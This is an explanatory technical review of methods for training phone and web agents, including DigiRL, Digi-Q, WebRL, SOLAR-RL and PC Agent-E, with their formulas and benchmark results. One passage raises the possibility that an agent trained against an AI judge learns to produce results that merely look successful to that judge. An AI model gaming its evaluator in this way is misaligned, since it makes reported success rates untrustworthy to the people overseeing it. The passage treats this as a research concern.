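Two other methods avoid these drawbacks by using only recordings. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with 312 recordings of Windows tasks, which two people made in one day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote out the reasoning that might have led to each human action. It then used each recorded screen and the human's earlier actions to suggest other reasonable next actions.

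This produced about 27,000 training examples, roughly nine for each recorded step. PC Agent-E, based on the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL, was trained on them. On 141 Windows tasks, it succeeded about 2.4 times as often as the original model and 10% more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had supplied the suggestions. Training on the enriched recordings worked better than training on the human actions alone or on ten complete Claude runs for each of the same 312 tasks.

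PC Agent-E addresses a weakness of behaviour cloning, which treats every action except the recorded one as equally wrong. Its examples offer different responses to the same screen, rather than different versions of the interface as in TimeWarp's recordings. Like DAgger, the method labels screens with suitable actions, but it doesn't run the learner to collect those screens. Every example starts from a screen that a person reached, and nobody carries out the alternatives. If Claude suggests a menu that is a dead end, no screen in the recording would reveal the mistake.

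*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) simulates the feedback an agent would get from live attempts. At each recorded phone screen, the agent proposes eight actions. The system links the first proposal from every screen into one simulated attempt, the second proposals into another, and so on. It compares each action with the recorded one, using distance for taps and overlap for typed text, and ends the attempt at the first clear mismatch. Actions before the mismatch get a positive reward, and the mismatched action gets a penalty.

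The size of the reward depends on the whole attempt:

attempt reward = average action score + (attempt length / recording length) + 1 if the task is complete

For a ten-step recording, a perfect attempt scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An attempt with six perfect steps and then a mistake scores about 1 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.6. The agent learns which step went wrong, whereas a single score for success or failure would count equally against every step.

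This made training steadier. On recorded tasks of at least 14 steps, the agent's step accuracy peaked at about 66%, while standard reinforcement learning on the same recordings levelled off at 58–60%. On the live apps of AndroidWorld, the agent completed 33.7% of tasks after training on 15,000 recordings, compared with 33.3% for UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a supervised agent trained on 145,000 trajectories. UI-Venus-Navi-7B, another agent trained on stored data, reached 49.1% with nearly four times as many recorded steps as SOLAR-RL. Zhou and colleagues give no AndroidWorld score for their starting model, so it is unknown how much training improved its performance on live apps. Even without live software, training took 60 hours on 32 processors.

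The imagined attempts never leave the expert's path, because the next screen after each proposal always comes from the recording. As in an ordinary test of step accuracy, a valid shortcut that the expert didn't take counts as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't encounter pop-ups, delays or unusual app behaviour that the recordings lack. PC Agent-E has the same limitation. A recording can show that the expert didn't choose the toaster, but it doesn't contain the basket page that would have appeared if the expert had, so neither method can produce an example of taking the toaster out of the basket.

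## How DigiRL trains a phone agent by trial and error

An agent can learn what happens after a wrong tap by making one in running software. DigiRL, a training method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a phone agent about 1,500 attempts at each of two kinds of everyday task and trains it on the actions that seem to have helped. An earlier line of reinforcement learning on interfaces used simplified web pages and around a million attempts. DigiRL used emulated Android phones and live websites, and researchers later also used it as a baseline for web agents.

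### The phone, the tasks and the judge

DigiRL starts from Auto-UI, the phone agent that did well on recorded screens and badly on live ones. Auto-UI has about 1.3 billion parameters, 1.1 billion of them in the image encoder, which turns screenshots into numbers. DigiRL leaves the encoder unchanged. Each attempt begins on the home screen of an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The agent receives the last two screenshots and can tap, swipe, type, or press Home, Back or Enter.

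The instructions come from two parts of *Android in the Wild*. General tasks mostly involve looking up information, such as the menu at Burger King, and allow ten steps. Web Shopping tasks allow 20 steps and have three levels of difficulty. At the first level the agent only opens a shop's website, at the second it also searches for a product, and at the third it also selects the first result. Bai and colleagues left out Amazon and any task that adds an item to a basket, because these often trigger captchas, so the agent never practises removing an item from a basket. The agent trained on 545 General and 438 Web Shopping instructions, and the tests used 96 other instructions of each kind.

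The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the instruction, the current screenshot and a few human-labelled examples. If it judges the task complete, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. If the agent reaches the step limit first, the reward is 0.

The idea of using an AI judge for phone tasks came from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose best judge matched human judgments on 92.9% of Android attempts. With an AI judge, developers don't have to write a separate check for every instruction. But DigiRL's judge stops an attempt at the first sign of success, so the agent doesn't have to learn when to stop. DigiRL's tests therefore can't show whether training stops agents from declaring a task finished too early, which was a recurring failure of desktop agents.

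The judge's average error of 2.8% seems to describe success rates rather than single verdicts. Bai and colleagues published the success rates that the judge and human raters gave ten agents on both kinds of task, and these differ by 2.9 percentage points on average. If the judge wrongly accepts one attempt and wrongly rejects another, the success rate stays the same. The judge may therefore be wrong about individual attempts more than 2.8% of the time, which matters because DigiRL learns from individual attempts.

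Collecting attempts is slow because the agent has to wait for an app or website to respond after every tap. Bai and colleagues spread up to 64 emulators over several machines with 128 processors in total, and completed 3.55 attempts per minute. At that speed, 1,000 attempts take just under five hours. With 64 processors, the distributed system completed 1.74 attempts per minute, compared with 0.74 when all the emulators ran on one machine.

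DigiRL waits for a whole batch of attempts to finish before it updates the agent, so one slow website can hold up training. Hu and colleagues describe later systems that avoid this wait, such as DistRL, in which many devices collect attempts while a central machine trains the agent. *STAMP* (2026) describes a phone agent that still starts with supervised training and then learns by online reinforcement learning. Its virtual phones and its training run in parallel.

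### From weighted to filtered imitation

DigiRL builds on advantage-weighted regression, a method that Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, tested on simulated bodies that learned to walk, run and kick. It trains a policy to imitate its own past actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. In DigiRL's notation, training maximises the average of

log π(a | s, c) · exp(A(s, a, c)/β)

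Here s is the state, a is the action, c is the instruction, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is expected to turn out than the policy's average from the same state. The temperature β, a positive number, controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With β = 0.1, an action with an advantage of 0.2 gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, and one with an advantage of −0.1 gets e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. With a very large β, every weight is close to 1 and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning on the agent's own attempts.

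Peng and colleagues derive these weights from a constrained problem. They look for the policy that improves most on μ, the policy that collected the data, without moving too far from it. The approximate solution is

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy has to stay close to μ because the advantages come from situations that μ reached, and a very different policy would reach others.

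The formula also multiplies the old probability of each action, so an action that μ never takes keeps a probability of zero. An agent that never presses Back after a wrong tap can't learn to do so from this update. It first has to press Back by chance, which is why DigiRL picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities during training instead of always taking the most likely one.

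To avoid having to tune β, Bai and colleagues replaced the weights with a hard filter. DigiRL keeps actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold, drops the rest, and minimises

L = −Σ log π(a | s, c)

over the actions it keeps. This is the behaviour cloning loss again. Each update still trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions, but the agent made the recordings itself, and their results determine which actions it copies.

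Filtered behaviour cloning also uses the agent's own attempts, but the version that Bai and colleagues compared with DigiRL filters whole attempts. It copies every action in a successful attempt, including any detours, and ignores failed attempts. DigiRL first selects attempts and then selects steps within them.

### Choosing attempts and steps

To select attempts, DigiRL trains a small network to predict the chance of success from the instruction alone. This prediction is the instruction-level value, V(c). If r is the final reward, the score of an attempt is

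r − V(c)

Suppose the network predicts a 90% chance that the agent will open Walmart's website. The attempt scores 0.1 if the agent succeeds and −0.9 if it fails. If the predicted chance of finding headphones on Costco's website is 20%, a success scores 0.8 and a failure −0.2. DigiRL keeps the attempts with the highest scores, so successes on hard tasks take priority. As the agent gets better at a task, its predicted chance of success rises and its successes score lower, which shifts training towards tasks the agent has only begun to solve.

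Another small network estimates the chance of success from the current state. This step-level value, V(s), lets DigiRL judge an action by whether it improved the agent's position. Both networks learn by minimising

−[r log V + (1 − r) log(1 − V)]

A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.22 to this loss if the attempt succeeds and 1.61 if it fails, so the networks learn to give probabilities that match how often attempts succeed.

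The advantage of action aₕ at step h, in an attempt that ends at step H, is

A = w + (1 − w) · [V(sₕ₊₁) + rₕ − V(sₕ)], with w = λᴴ⁻ʰ · r

The reward rₕ for the step itself is 0 until the task is complete, so the part in square brackets is usually the change in the estimated chance of success. The term w gives credit for the final result. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so w halves with every step further from the end.

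The threshold is 1/H, or 0.1 for a ten-step task. This is how much each step would add if the estimated chance of success rose evenly from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to two steps of a successful ten-step attempt.

| Step | Value before | Value after | w | Advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 | Keep |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004 | 0.004 + 0.996 × (−0.1) ≈ −0.10 | Drop |

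Step 2 might be a tap on the toaster advertisement. If the agent then presses Back and the value rises back from 0.3 to 0.4, step 3 has an advantage of about 0.107 and narrowly passes the threshold. DigiRL can therefore train the agent to leave the toaster page without training it to open the page. Filtered behaviour cloning would copy both actions. Lauffer and colleagues likewise did not train the student to copy its own turns.

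The filter is much stricter about early steps than late ones. At step 9 of a successful attempt, w is 0.5, so DigiRL keeps the action unless the value falls by more than 0.8. At step 8, it allows a fall of up to 0.2, so a wasted step near the end will usually pass. At step 2, the action has to raise the value by nearly 0.1, and the outcome of the attempt hardly matters, so the selection of early steps depends mostly on how accurately the network estimates V(s).

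Relying on V(s) for early steps helps when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a good search raises the value from 0.3 to 0.5, but the app crashes three steps later. The attempt fails, so r and w are both 0, but the search still has an advantage of 0.2. A method that judged each action only by the final result would treat the search as a mistake. However, DigiRL can use this step only if the failed attempt passes the first filter, which ranks every successful attempt above every failed one.

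The complete procedure has two phases:

1. Auto-UI makes 608 attempts at General tasks or 528 at Web Shopping tasks, and the judge scores them.
2. The step-level value network and the policy train on these stored attempts. In this offline phase, DigiRL skips the first filter and draws on every successful attempt.
3. The updated agent makes 16 new attempts, which the judge scores and the system adds to its store.
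4. Both value networks train on the stored attempts, and the policy trains on the steps that pass both filters.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the agent has made about 1,000 new attempts.

### How much each part adds

The table gives success rates on the test instructions, according to the AI judge. The methods that use only stored attempts had about 1,550 for General tasks and 1,300 for Web Shopping, roughly as many as the online methods used in total.

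| Training | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning of human recordings (Auto-UI) | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Filtered cloning, stored attempts only | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, stored attempts only | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning, stored and new attempts | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, stored and new attempts | 71.9% | 67.2% |

On Web Shopping tasks, the full version of DigiRL had a success rate 49.5 percentage points higher than Auto-UI's. Filtered cloning, which trains the agent to imitate its own successes, accounts for 28.1 of those points when it uses stored attempts. New attempts add 12.0, and DigiRL's own algorithm adds the last 9.4. On General tasks, the same three steps add 36.1, 10.8 and 10.4 points. Filtered cloning therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement on both sets of tasks.

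How much of the gain is credited to each of the last two steps depends on which is added first. With only stored attempts, DigiRL's algorithm added 12.1 points on General tasks and nothing on Web Shopping, where it helped only in combination with new attempts.

Replacing human recordings with the agent's own successes changes several things at once. The successes contain screens that the agent reaches itself, show more recent versions of the websites, come from the same emulators, kinds of instruction and judge as the test, and exclude failed attempts. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of selection separately, using Auto-UI and a different set of Android tasks. Auto-UI completed 15 of 96 tasks before further training, 18.9 on average after training on all of its own attempts, and 26.0 after training only on the steps that an AI judge considered useful, so selection accounted for about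 two-thirds of the total gain.

The "expert" human recordings also included many failures. Pan and colleagues checked a sample from *Android in the Wild* and found that about 36% had not completed the task, because people had stopped early, done the wrong task or got a detail wrong. Auto-UI learned from this dataset, so some of its weakness may come from imitating failed attempts. Bai and colleagues didn't train an agent on only the successful human recordings, so their results don't show how much of the 28-point and 36-point gains came from removing bad examples.

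New attempts helped even though the total number of attempts stayed about the same. One likely reason is that a better agent gets further into each task and so practises its later steps. Another is that the stored attempts were already out of date when online training began. The websites change so quickly that a DigiRL agent performed worse within days once its training stopped. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

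The full version of DigiRL did about as well on new Web Shopping instructions (67.2%) as on those it had trained on (68.2%), and better on new General instructions (71.9%) than on old ones (63.5%), which means it hadn't simply memorised solutions. But every shop in the test also appeared in training, and the test instructions often changed only the product, so the results don't show that the agent could use an unfamiliar shop.

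CogAgent, a larger model with 18 billion parameters that learned from recordings, did better than Auto-UI but much worse than DigiRL. It completed 38.5% of Web Shopping tasks and 25.0% of General ones. GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro, among the strongest general models in early 2024, completed at most 17.7% of either kind with specially designed prompts. Current models are far more capable than these.

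### Fewer unrecovered mistakes

Human raters sorted the agents' failures into three main types:

- The agent makes a mistake, such as opening the wrong search page, and doesn't recover.
- The agent gets stuck on the right path, for instance by repeatedly missing the link it wants to tap.
- The agent stops at the wrong goal, such as a MacBook on Costco's website when the user asked for one on eBay's.

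Reinforcement learning made all three less common, but the largest and most consistent drop was in failures to recover from a mistake. In one attempt to find the menu of the restaurant In-N-Out, Auto-UI opened voice input by accident and never left that screen. On Best Buy's website, the agent trained with DigiRL repeatedly returned from wrong pages where Auto-UI remained stuck. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent moves towards screens with a higher estimated chance of success, and that this estimate is usually higher for the original screen than for a dead end.

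These results fit the idea that recordings of experts don't prepare an agent for its own mistakes. But the raters counted failures as a share of all attempts, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes will have fewer unrecovered ones, even if it is no better at recovering. To measure recovery, Bai and colleagues would have had to start both agents from the same wrong screen and count how often each completed the task.

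DigiRL's agents also took shorter routes than those trained with filtered cloning. Averaged over two training runs, their successful attempts took 4.7 steps on General tasks and 6.9 on Web Shopping, compared with 6.3 and 8.2 for filtered cloning. The step filter should have this effect, since it removes detours from the examples. The difference on Web Shopping is less reliable, because one DigiRL run averaged 7.2 steps per success, slightly more than the 6.9 of the better filtered-cloning run.

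### What happens when parts are removed

Bai and colleagues repeated the Web Shopping training with some of DigiRL's components removed or replaced. Training the value networks to minimise squared error instead of the logarithmic loss lowered performance by about 12%, as did removing the step-level advantage. Without that advantage, the agent still had the filter that favours successes on hard tasks, and it learned about 25% faster than with filtered cloning. Ordinary advantage-weighted regression, which lacks both this filter and DigiRL's formula for the advantage, did worse than the full method.

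The hard filter was mainly a convenience. When the researchers put the exponential weights back into DigiRL and tuned the temperature extensively, the best result was about the same as with the filter.

The order in which the agent learned suggests why easy tasks help with hard ones. It first improved at opening a shop's website, then at searching it, and then at selecting a result. Each level includes the one before it, so an agent that can't yet open Costco's website will never be rewarded for searching there. This makes the tasks unusually suitable for trial and error, because a beginner given only long tasks would have almost no successes to learn from.

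On General tasks, an agent that skipped offline training on stored attempts learned more slowly online, although it ended at a similar level. On a set of Google search tasks that an agent could mostly solve in ten steps, both DigiRL and filtered cloning learned faster with a limit of 20 steps than with a limit of ten, probably because a longer attempt gives the agent more chances to succeed. Under either limit, DigiRL reached the same success rate about 100 attempts sooner than filtered cloning.

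### How precise the results are

Each online result is an average of only two training runs, tested on 96 instructions. With so few instructions, a success rate of 67% has a standard error of nearly five points. DigiRL completes about nine more tasks than filtered cloning on Web Shopping and ten more on General. Because it does better on both, the algorithm probably helps, but its true effect could easily be 50% smaller or larger than measured.

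Human ratings support DigiRL's lead after online training. For the best run of each method, people put DigiRL ahead by 10.6 points on General tasks and 7.3 on Web Shopping. The ratings don't support its lead after training on stored attempts alone. On General tasks, the judge put DigiRL's best offline run 10.4 points ahead of filtered cloning's (63.5% to 53.1%), but people put it only 1.1 points ahead (56.3% to 55.2%).

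An agent that learns from an AI judge may learn to favour results that look successful to that judge. The same judge also scored the test, so this habit would raise the reported success rate. For the full version of DigiRL, the judge's scores and people's scores differed by about three points, or three tasks, which is too small a difference to confirm or rule out the problem.

The published text also differs from the results table in several places. It gives DigiRL's online success rate as 75% on General tasks and 61.4% on Web Shopping, but the table has 71.9% and 67.2%. The conclusion gives 68.2%, which is the table's score for Web Shopping on training instructions. The table is probably right, because the abstract repeats its Web Shopping figures. If 61.4% were correct, DigiRL's lead over filtered cloning on Web Shopping would shrink from 9.4 points to 3.6. In the comparison with human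 raters, the best Web Shopping run scored 71.9%, which is also hard to reconcile with an average of 67.2% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points over two runs.

The two kinds of task leave out much of what people do with phones. The agent never logged in, made a payment or changed an account, and a wrong tap only wasted time. The formula for the advantage has no term for harm, so an agent that learned this way on real accounts would need other safeguards against harmful mistakes.

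### Digi-Q and actions the agent never tried

DigiRL can judge an action only after the agent has taken it, because V(s) needs the screen that comes next. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes a screen and a proposed action and estimates the chance of success, called a Q-value and written Q(s, a). At each stored screen, Auto-UI proposes 16 actions, the network ranks them, and the new policy learns to imitate the best one if its Q-value exceeds V(s). The agent makes no new attempts during training.

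The network learns Q(s, a) by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate towards

r + γV(s′)

where s′ is the next screen and γ discounts later rewards. This links attempts that pass through similar screens. One stored attempt might find a kettle after many detours, while another goes straight to the search results and then fails. The direct route gets a high value because it leads to a screen from which the first attempt succeeded, so the agent can learn a short, successful route that appears in neither attempt. When the researchers trained the network only on final outcomes, the agent's success rate on Web Shopping was 37.5% instead of 58.0%.

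Digi-Q also starts by training a general-purpose vision model to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen, because such models often can't tell what a click will do. A successful search, for example, replaces most of the page, while a tap that misses its target changes almost nothing. Without this stage, the agent reached only 31.9%.

The table compares the methods on the same kinds of task as before.

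| Training | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-UI, before further training | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| DigiRL, stored attempts only | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, stored attempts only | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, stored and new attempts | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q did about as well using only stored attempts as DigiRL did using new ones. Better use of old attempts can therefore replace some live practice, but not all of it, because the stored attempts came from Auto-UI acting in running software and included its mistakes and their consequences. The expert recordings behind SOLAR-RL don't show the consequences of such mistakes.

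Scores can also change a lot between tests. DigiRL's online result on Web Shopping was about ten points lower than in 2024. Newegg's website had begun to block the agent, and Costco's no longer let it press Enter. Yet Auto-UI scored 25.0%, up from 17.7%, with no further training. That gain of seven tasks is almost as large as DigiRL's original lead over filtered cloning, so agents can be compared safely only if they were tested at about the same time.

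When Bai and colleagues kept Digi-Q's value networks but trained the policy with advantage-weighted regression on the original actions, its success rate on Web Shopping was 19.4%, below Auto-UI's 25.0%. They suggest that this method keeps the policy too close to the one that collected the data. But Digi-Q's policy had moved only slightly further by their measure, with a divergence of 3.28 compared with 2.84 for the regression-trained policy, so Digi-Q's choice among 16 actions probably matters more than the distance. The result also doesn't show that DigiRL's filters are ineffective, since DigiRL reached 47.6% from stored attempts with its own value networks.

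Digi-Q's estimates become less reliable as the agent's behaviour differs more from the stored attempts. Bai and colleagues list this as an obstacle to using the Q-value network for continued online training, where the agent would keep reaching screens that Auto-UI never saw.

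## How WebRL builds a web agent's tasks from its failures

DigiRL's phone agent practised on a fixed list of about 500 instructions for each kind of task. A fixed list becomes less useful as training goes on, because the agent soon masters some tasks and almost never succeeds at others. WebRL, a training method for web agents, adds new tasks during training, based on instructions the agent failed to carry out.

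Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, set out to solve three problems:

- **Few training tasks.** Benchmarks with running websites usually provide tasks for testing but few or none for training.
- **Rare rewards.** The agent finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, and even a perfect run takes about ten steps on average.
- **Forgetting.** Training on new tasks can weaken skills from earlier ones, as it did for the models trained on TimeWarp.

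### WebArena-Lite and its scripted recordings

The agent practises in WebArena, a set of imitation websites that researchers run on their own machines. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes them as Docker containers, packages of software that behave the same way wherever they run. The sites include a forum like Reddit, the code-hosting service GitLab, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a map.

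WebArena has 812 tasks, but some are faulty. According to *WebATLAS* (2025), people could complete only 78%. In *VisualAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore selected 165 tasks that each use a single website, and corrected wrong answers and overly strict scoring rules to create WebArena-Lite. An automatic check compares the agent's answer, its final page or the content it changed with the expected result.

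They also created 1,186 recordings for training. Five of the researchers wrote scripts for about 40 kinds of task and ran them on the websites with different details, such as product names and prices. Qi and colleagues call these recordings human-labelled, although scripts performed the tasks. A script goes straight to its goal, and Liu and colleagues note that scripted recordings are unlikely to contain any trial and error. In two of their other test environments, a simulated household and a web-design task, cloned models did significantly better when the training data included recovery from errors.

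The main agent in WebRL is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. It receives the instruction, its earlier actions and a simplified version of the page's code in which every clickable element has a number. With each action, it can write a short note to record something it will need later, such as a price.

### One phase of training

Training starts with behaviour cloning on the 1,186 recordings. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, found this stage important for a later web agent too. The cloned agent then attempts the training instructions, and those it fails become the first failed set. The original recordings go into a replay buffer, a store of successful attempts for later training.

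Eight phases follow, each with the same steps:

1. GPT-4o receives some of the failed instructions as examples and writes new ones for the same website.
2. A network called the critic estimates the agent's chance of completing each new task from its starting page. The system keeps tasks with scores between 0.05 and 0.75, and GPT-4o removes any that the website can't support. This continues until there are 500 tasks.
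3. The agent attempts these tasks.
4. A separate model, the judge, decides whether each attempt succeeded.
5. The policy and the critic train on the new attempts, including the failures, and on some of the old successes.
6. New successes join the replay buffer, and newly failed instructions join the failed set.

The lower limit in step 2 makes rewards more frequent. If the agent had a 2% chance of completing each of 500 tasks, it would succeed about ten times, compared with about 150 times if it had a 30% chance. The upper limit removes tasks that the agent can already do reliably.

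Some new tasks are clearer or easier versions of failed ones. An early instruction asked for order quantities from the shop's report on best-selling products for October 2022, "for the year". A later one removed the ambiguity by asking for the same kind of report "with a yearly interval". According to Qi and colleagues, success on the clearer task helped the agent complete the original. Other new tasks are harder, such as comparing the largest pending order with the largest completed one over 14 months.

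The curriculum still depends on human knowledge of the websites. For the filter in step 2, the researchers wrote a list of things that particular sites can't do. For example, the map has no weather reports, and the shop has no way to change a delivery address. A new website would need its own list. The researchers also told GPT-4o to reuse the names of places, users and products from the failed instructions, because a task about an invented product might be impossible. The wording of the request to GPT-4o mattered much less. Three versions led to final success rates of 40.6%, 42.4% and 43.6%.

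### How the policy changes

In each phase, WebRL tries to increase the expected reward without moving the policy too far from π_ref, the policy at the end of the previous phase. It does this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, so a larger β keeps them closer together. The ideal solution is

π*(a | s, I) = π_ref(a | s, I) · exp(A(s, a, I)/β)

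Here I is the instruction, s is the current page with the agent's earlier actions, a is the next action and A is its advantage. Taking logarithms gives β log(π*/π_ref) = A. WebRL trains the policy π to satisfy this equation as closely as possible by minimising the average of

L = (β log[π(a | s, I)/π_ref(a | s, I)] − A(s, a, I))²

The critic's estimate of the chance of success, V, provides the advantage:

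A = λ[r + V(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − λ)[R − V(s)]

In this formula, s′ is the next state, r is the reward for the step and R is the final reward for the attempt. With λ = 0.5, the immediate change in the estimate and the final result count equally.

Suppose a click on a kettle in the search results raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent goes on to complete the purchase. The click earns no reward of its own, so

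A = 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4

The target ratio of new to old probability is e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 if β = 1, and e⁴ ≈ 55 if β = 0.1. If the old policy gave this click a probability of 1%, the new target is 1.5% with β = 1 and 55% with β = 0.1. A few lucky attempts can therefore change the policy drastically when β is small.

The table applies the formula to good and bad clicks in successful and failed attempts.

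| Value before | Value after | Result of the attempt | Advantage | Target ratio, β = 1 | Target ratio, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Success | 0.40 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Success | 0.25 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Failure | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Failure | −0.25 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

When the advantage is negative, WebRL's loss makes the action less likely. DigiRL instead leaves such actions out of training. Advantage-weighted regression gives them a small positive weight, so it can make a bad action more likely if the data contain no better one for that page.

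But the table also shows that the final result can outweigh the quality of a step. The second row could be a click on the toaster advertisement in an attempt where the agent later recovered, and WebRL would make that click more likely. The third row is a good click that WebRL makes less likely because the agent made a mistake later.

The experiments used a discount that reduces the first of these errors. It multiplies later rewards and values by 0.9 for each step into the future, so a final reward of 1 counts as only 0.43 eight steps before the end. The toaster click would then have an advantage of about −0.05 instead of 0.25. But the discount would also lower the advantage of the good click in a failed attempt from −0.10 to −0.13, making that error worse.

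Qi and colleagues tested values of β from 0.01 to 10 over a single phase. The smallest value gave poor results, which they attribute to overfitting to the newest attempts. Without the replay buffer, values of 1 or more restricted the policy's updates too much. With the buffer, performance stayed high even for large β.

This loss can use attempts by earlier versions of the agent, which reduces the need for slow interaction with the websites. The researchers rejected direct preference optimisation, another common training method, because it learns from pairs of alternatives. Collecting those pairs would mean returning to exactly the same page to try a second action, which is as difficult on a website as on a desktop.

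The WebRL paper also reports that the squared loss worked better than a loss like that of advantage-weighted regression. However, only the agent trained with the squared loss learned from the replay buffer as well as new attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Practising old successes

The penalty compares the policy only with the one from the previous phase, so small changes could still add up over eight phases. The replay buffer counteracts this by training the agent again on old successes. Each phase uses at most twice as much old data as new.

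WebRL keeps old failures out of the buffer. When the researchers included them, the agent improved more slowly and less steadily. They attribute this to the problem in the table's third row, where a correct action gets a negative advantage because the attempt later failed. New failures can cause the same problem, but each phase uses its new failures only once.

WebRL also selects old actions by perplexity, which measures how improbable an action's text is under the current policy. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that the policy gives to each piece of the text. WebRL keeps actions with a perplexity between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5, which means an average probability between 50% and 95%. The table shows the success rate after one phase with different selections.

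| Old actions used, by average probability | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 29.1% |
| Above 95% | 27.9% |
| 50% to 95% | 31.5% |
| Below 50% | 23.0% |

The agent trained on the chosen range completed only four more tasks than the one trained on all the old actions, a difference that could be due to chance. Training only on unfamiliar actions was clearly worse. The filter may also have a drawback, because the probability the agent gives to an action it has largely forgotten can fall below 50%, which removes that action from training.

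WebRL reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. On the map site, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while its results on the shop and the shop's administration pages improved. Qi and colleagues suspect that improving on the two shop sites made the agent worse on the map site.

### Results on WebArena-Lite

The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Every form of reinforcement learning started from the cloned agent.

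| Training | Forum | GitLab | Shop administration | Map | Shop | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.8 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Filtered cloning | 52.6 | 20.0 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 23.0 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 57.9 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 28.5 |
| DigiRL | 57.9 | 26.7 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
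| WebRL | 63.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 36.7 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

WebRL completed 70 of the 165 tasks, compared with 50 for DigiRL and 34 for behaviour cloning. Its lead over DigiRL is probably real, because WebRL finished ahead of every other method in four training runs with different random seeds, and another model, GLM-4-9B, reached 43.0% with WebRL and 31.5% with DigiRL. Almost all of the lead comes from GitLab and the two shop sites, where WebRL completed six more tasks per site, compared with one more each on the forum and the map.

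A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, completed 23.0% of tasks after cloning and 49.1% after WebRL. With cloning alone, it completed only four more tasks than the smaller model, which suggests that the scripted recordings limited both models more than their size did.

Filtered cloning added only four tasks here, whereas in DigiRL's experiments it produced about four-fifths of the improvement. The training data can explain part of this difference, because filtered cloning and advantage-weighted regression used only the attempts from WebRL's first phase, while WebRL and DigiRL each had eight rounds of new attempts. Filtered cloning can achieve more when the agent keeps making new attempts. In *WebGym* (2026), an equivalent method used this way raised a web agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on a different set of tasks.

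### Long tasks and scrolling loops

The cloned agents succeeded noticeably less often as tasks got longer. DigiRL did better on medium-length tasks but did poorly on tasks of more than ten steps, where WebRL did best. However, a constant error rate per step would also produce such a decline, even if errors didn't compound.

Qi and colleagues' measure of task length may also favour WebRL. They defined length as the number of steps in the shortest successful run by any of the models, and excluded tasks that no model completed. The comparison therefore includes any task that only WebRL completed, as a success for WebRL and a failure for every other method.

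Many of the cloned agents' failures were loops. When a task required reading a table on the shop's administration pages, the cloned agent often kept scrolling down without getting closer to the answer. WebRL made such loops much less common and also reduced failures to recover from a mistake. In one example, after a search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing useful, the agent learned to search for "Pharmacy near CMU" instead of repeating the same search. An agent can practise this only after an unsuccessful search, which scripts that go straight to their goal are unlikely to include.

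Agents that never trained on these recordings get stuck too, so behaviour cloning can't be the only cause. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) found that getting stuck midway was the most common failure on WebArena-Lite for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was used without further training. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He et al., 2026) reviewed 102 failures by GPT-5.5, which was guided only by prompts, and traced 32 of them to scrolling up and down without finding anything new.

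### How much the new tasks contribute

Qi and colleagues repeated the eight phases with parts of WebRL removed. Without the penalty, they trained the policy with REINFORCE, a simpler method that makes actions more or less likely according to their advantage. Without new tasks, the agent kept practising on the 500 tasks from the first phase.

| Version | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Full WebRL | 42.4% |
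| Without new tasks, or without the penalty | 32.7% to 34.5% |
| Without the replay buffer | 24.8% |
| Without the penalty and the replay buffer | 20.0% |
| Cloned agent before reinforcement learning | 20.6% |

Removing the replay buffer hurt performance the most. With both the buffer and the penalty removed, the agent ended eight phases of live practice slightly below its starting point. Online training can therefore bring no improvement if the agent loses old skills as fast as it gains new ones.

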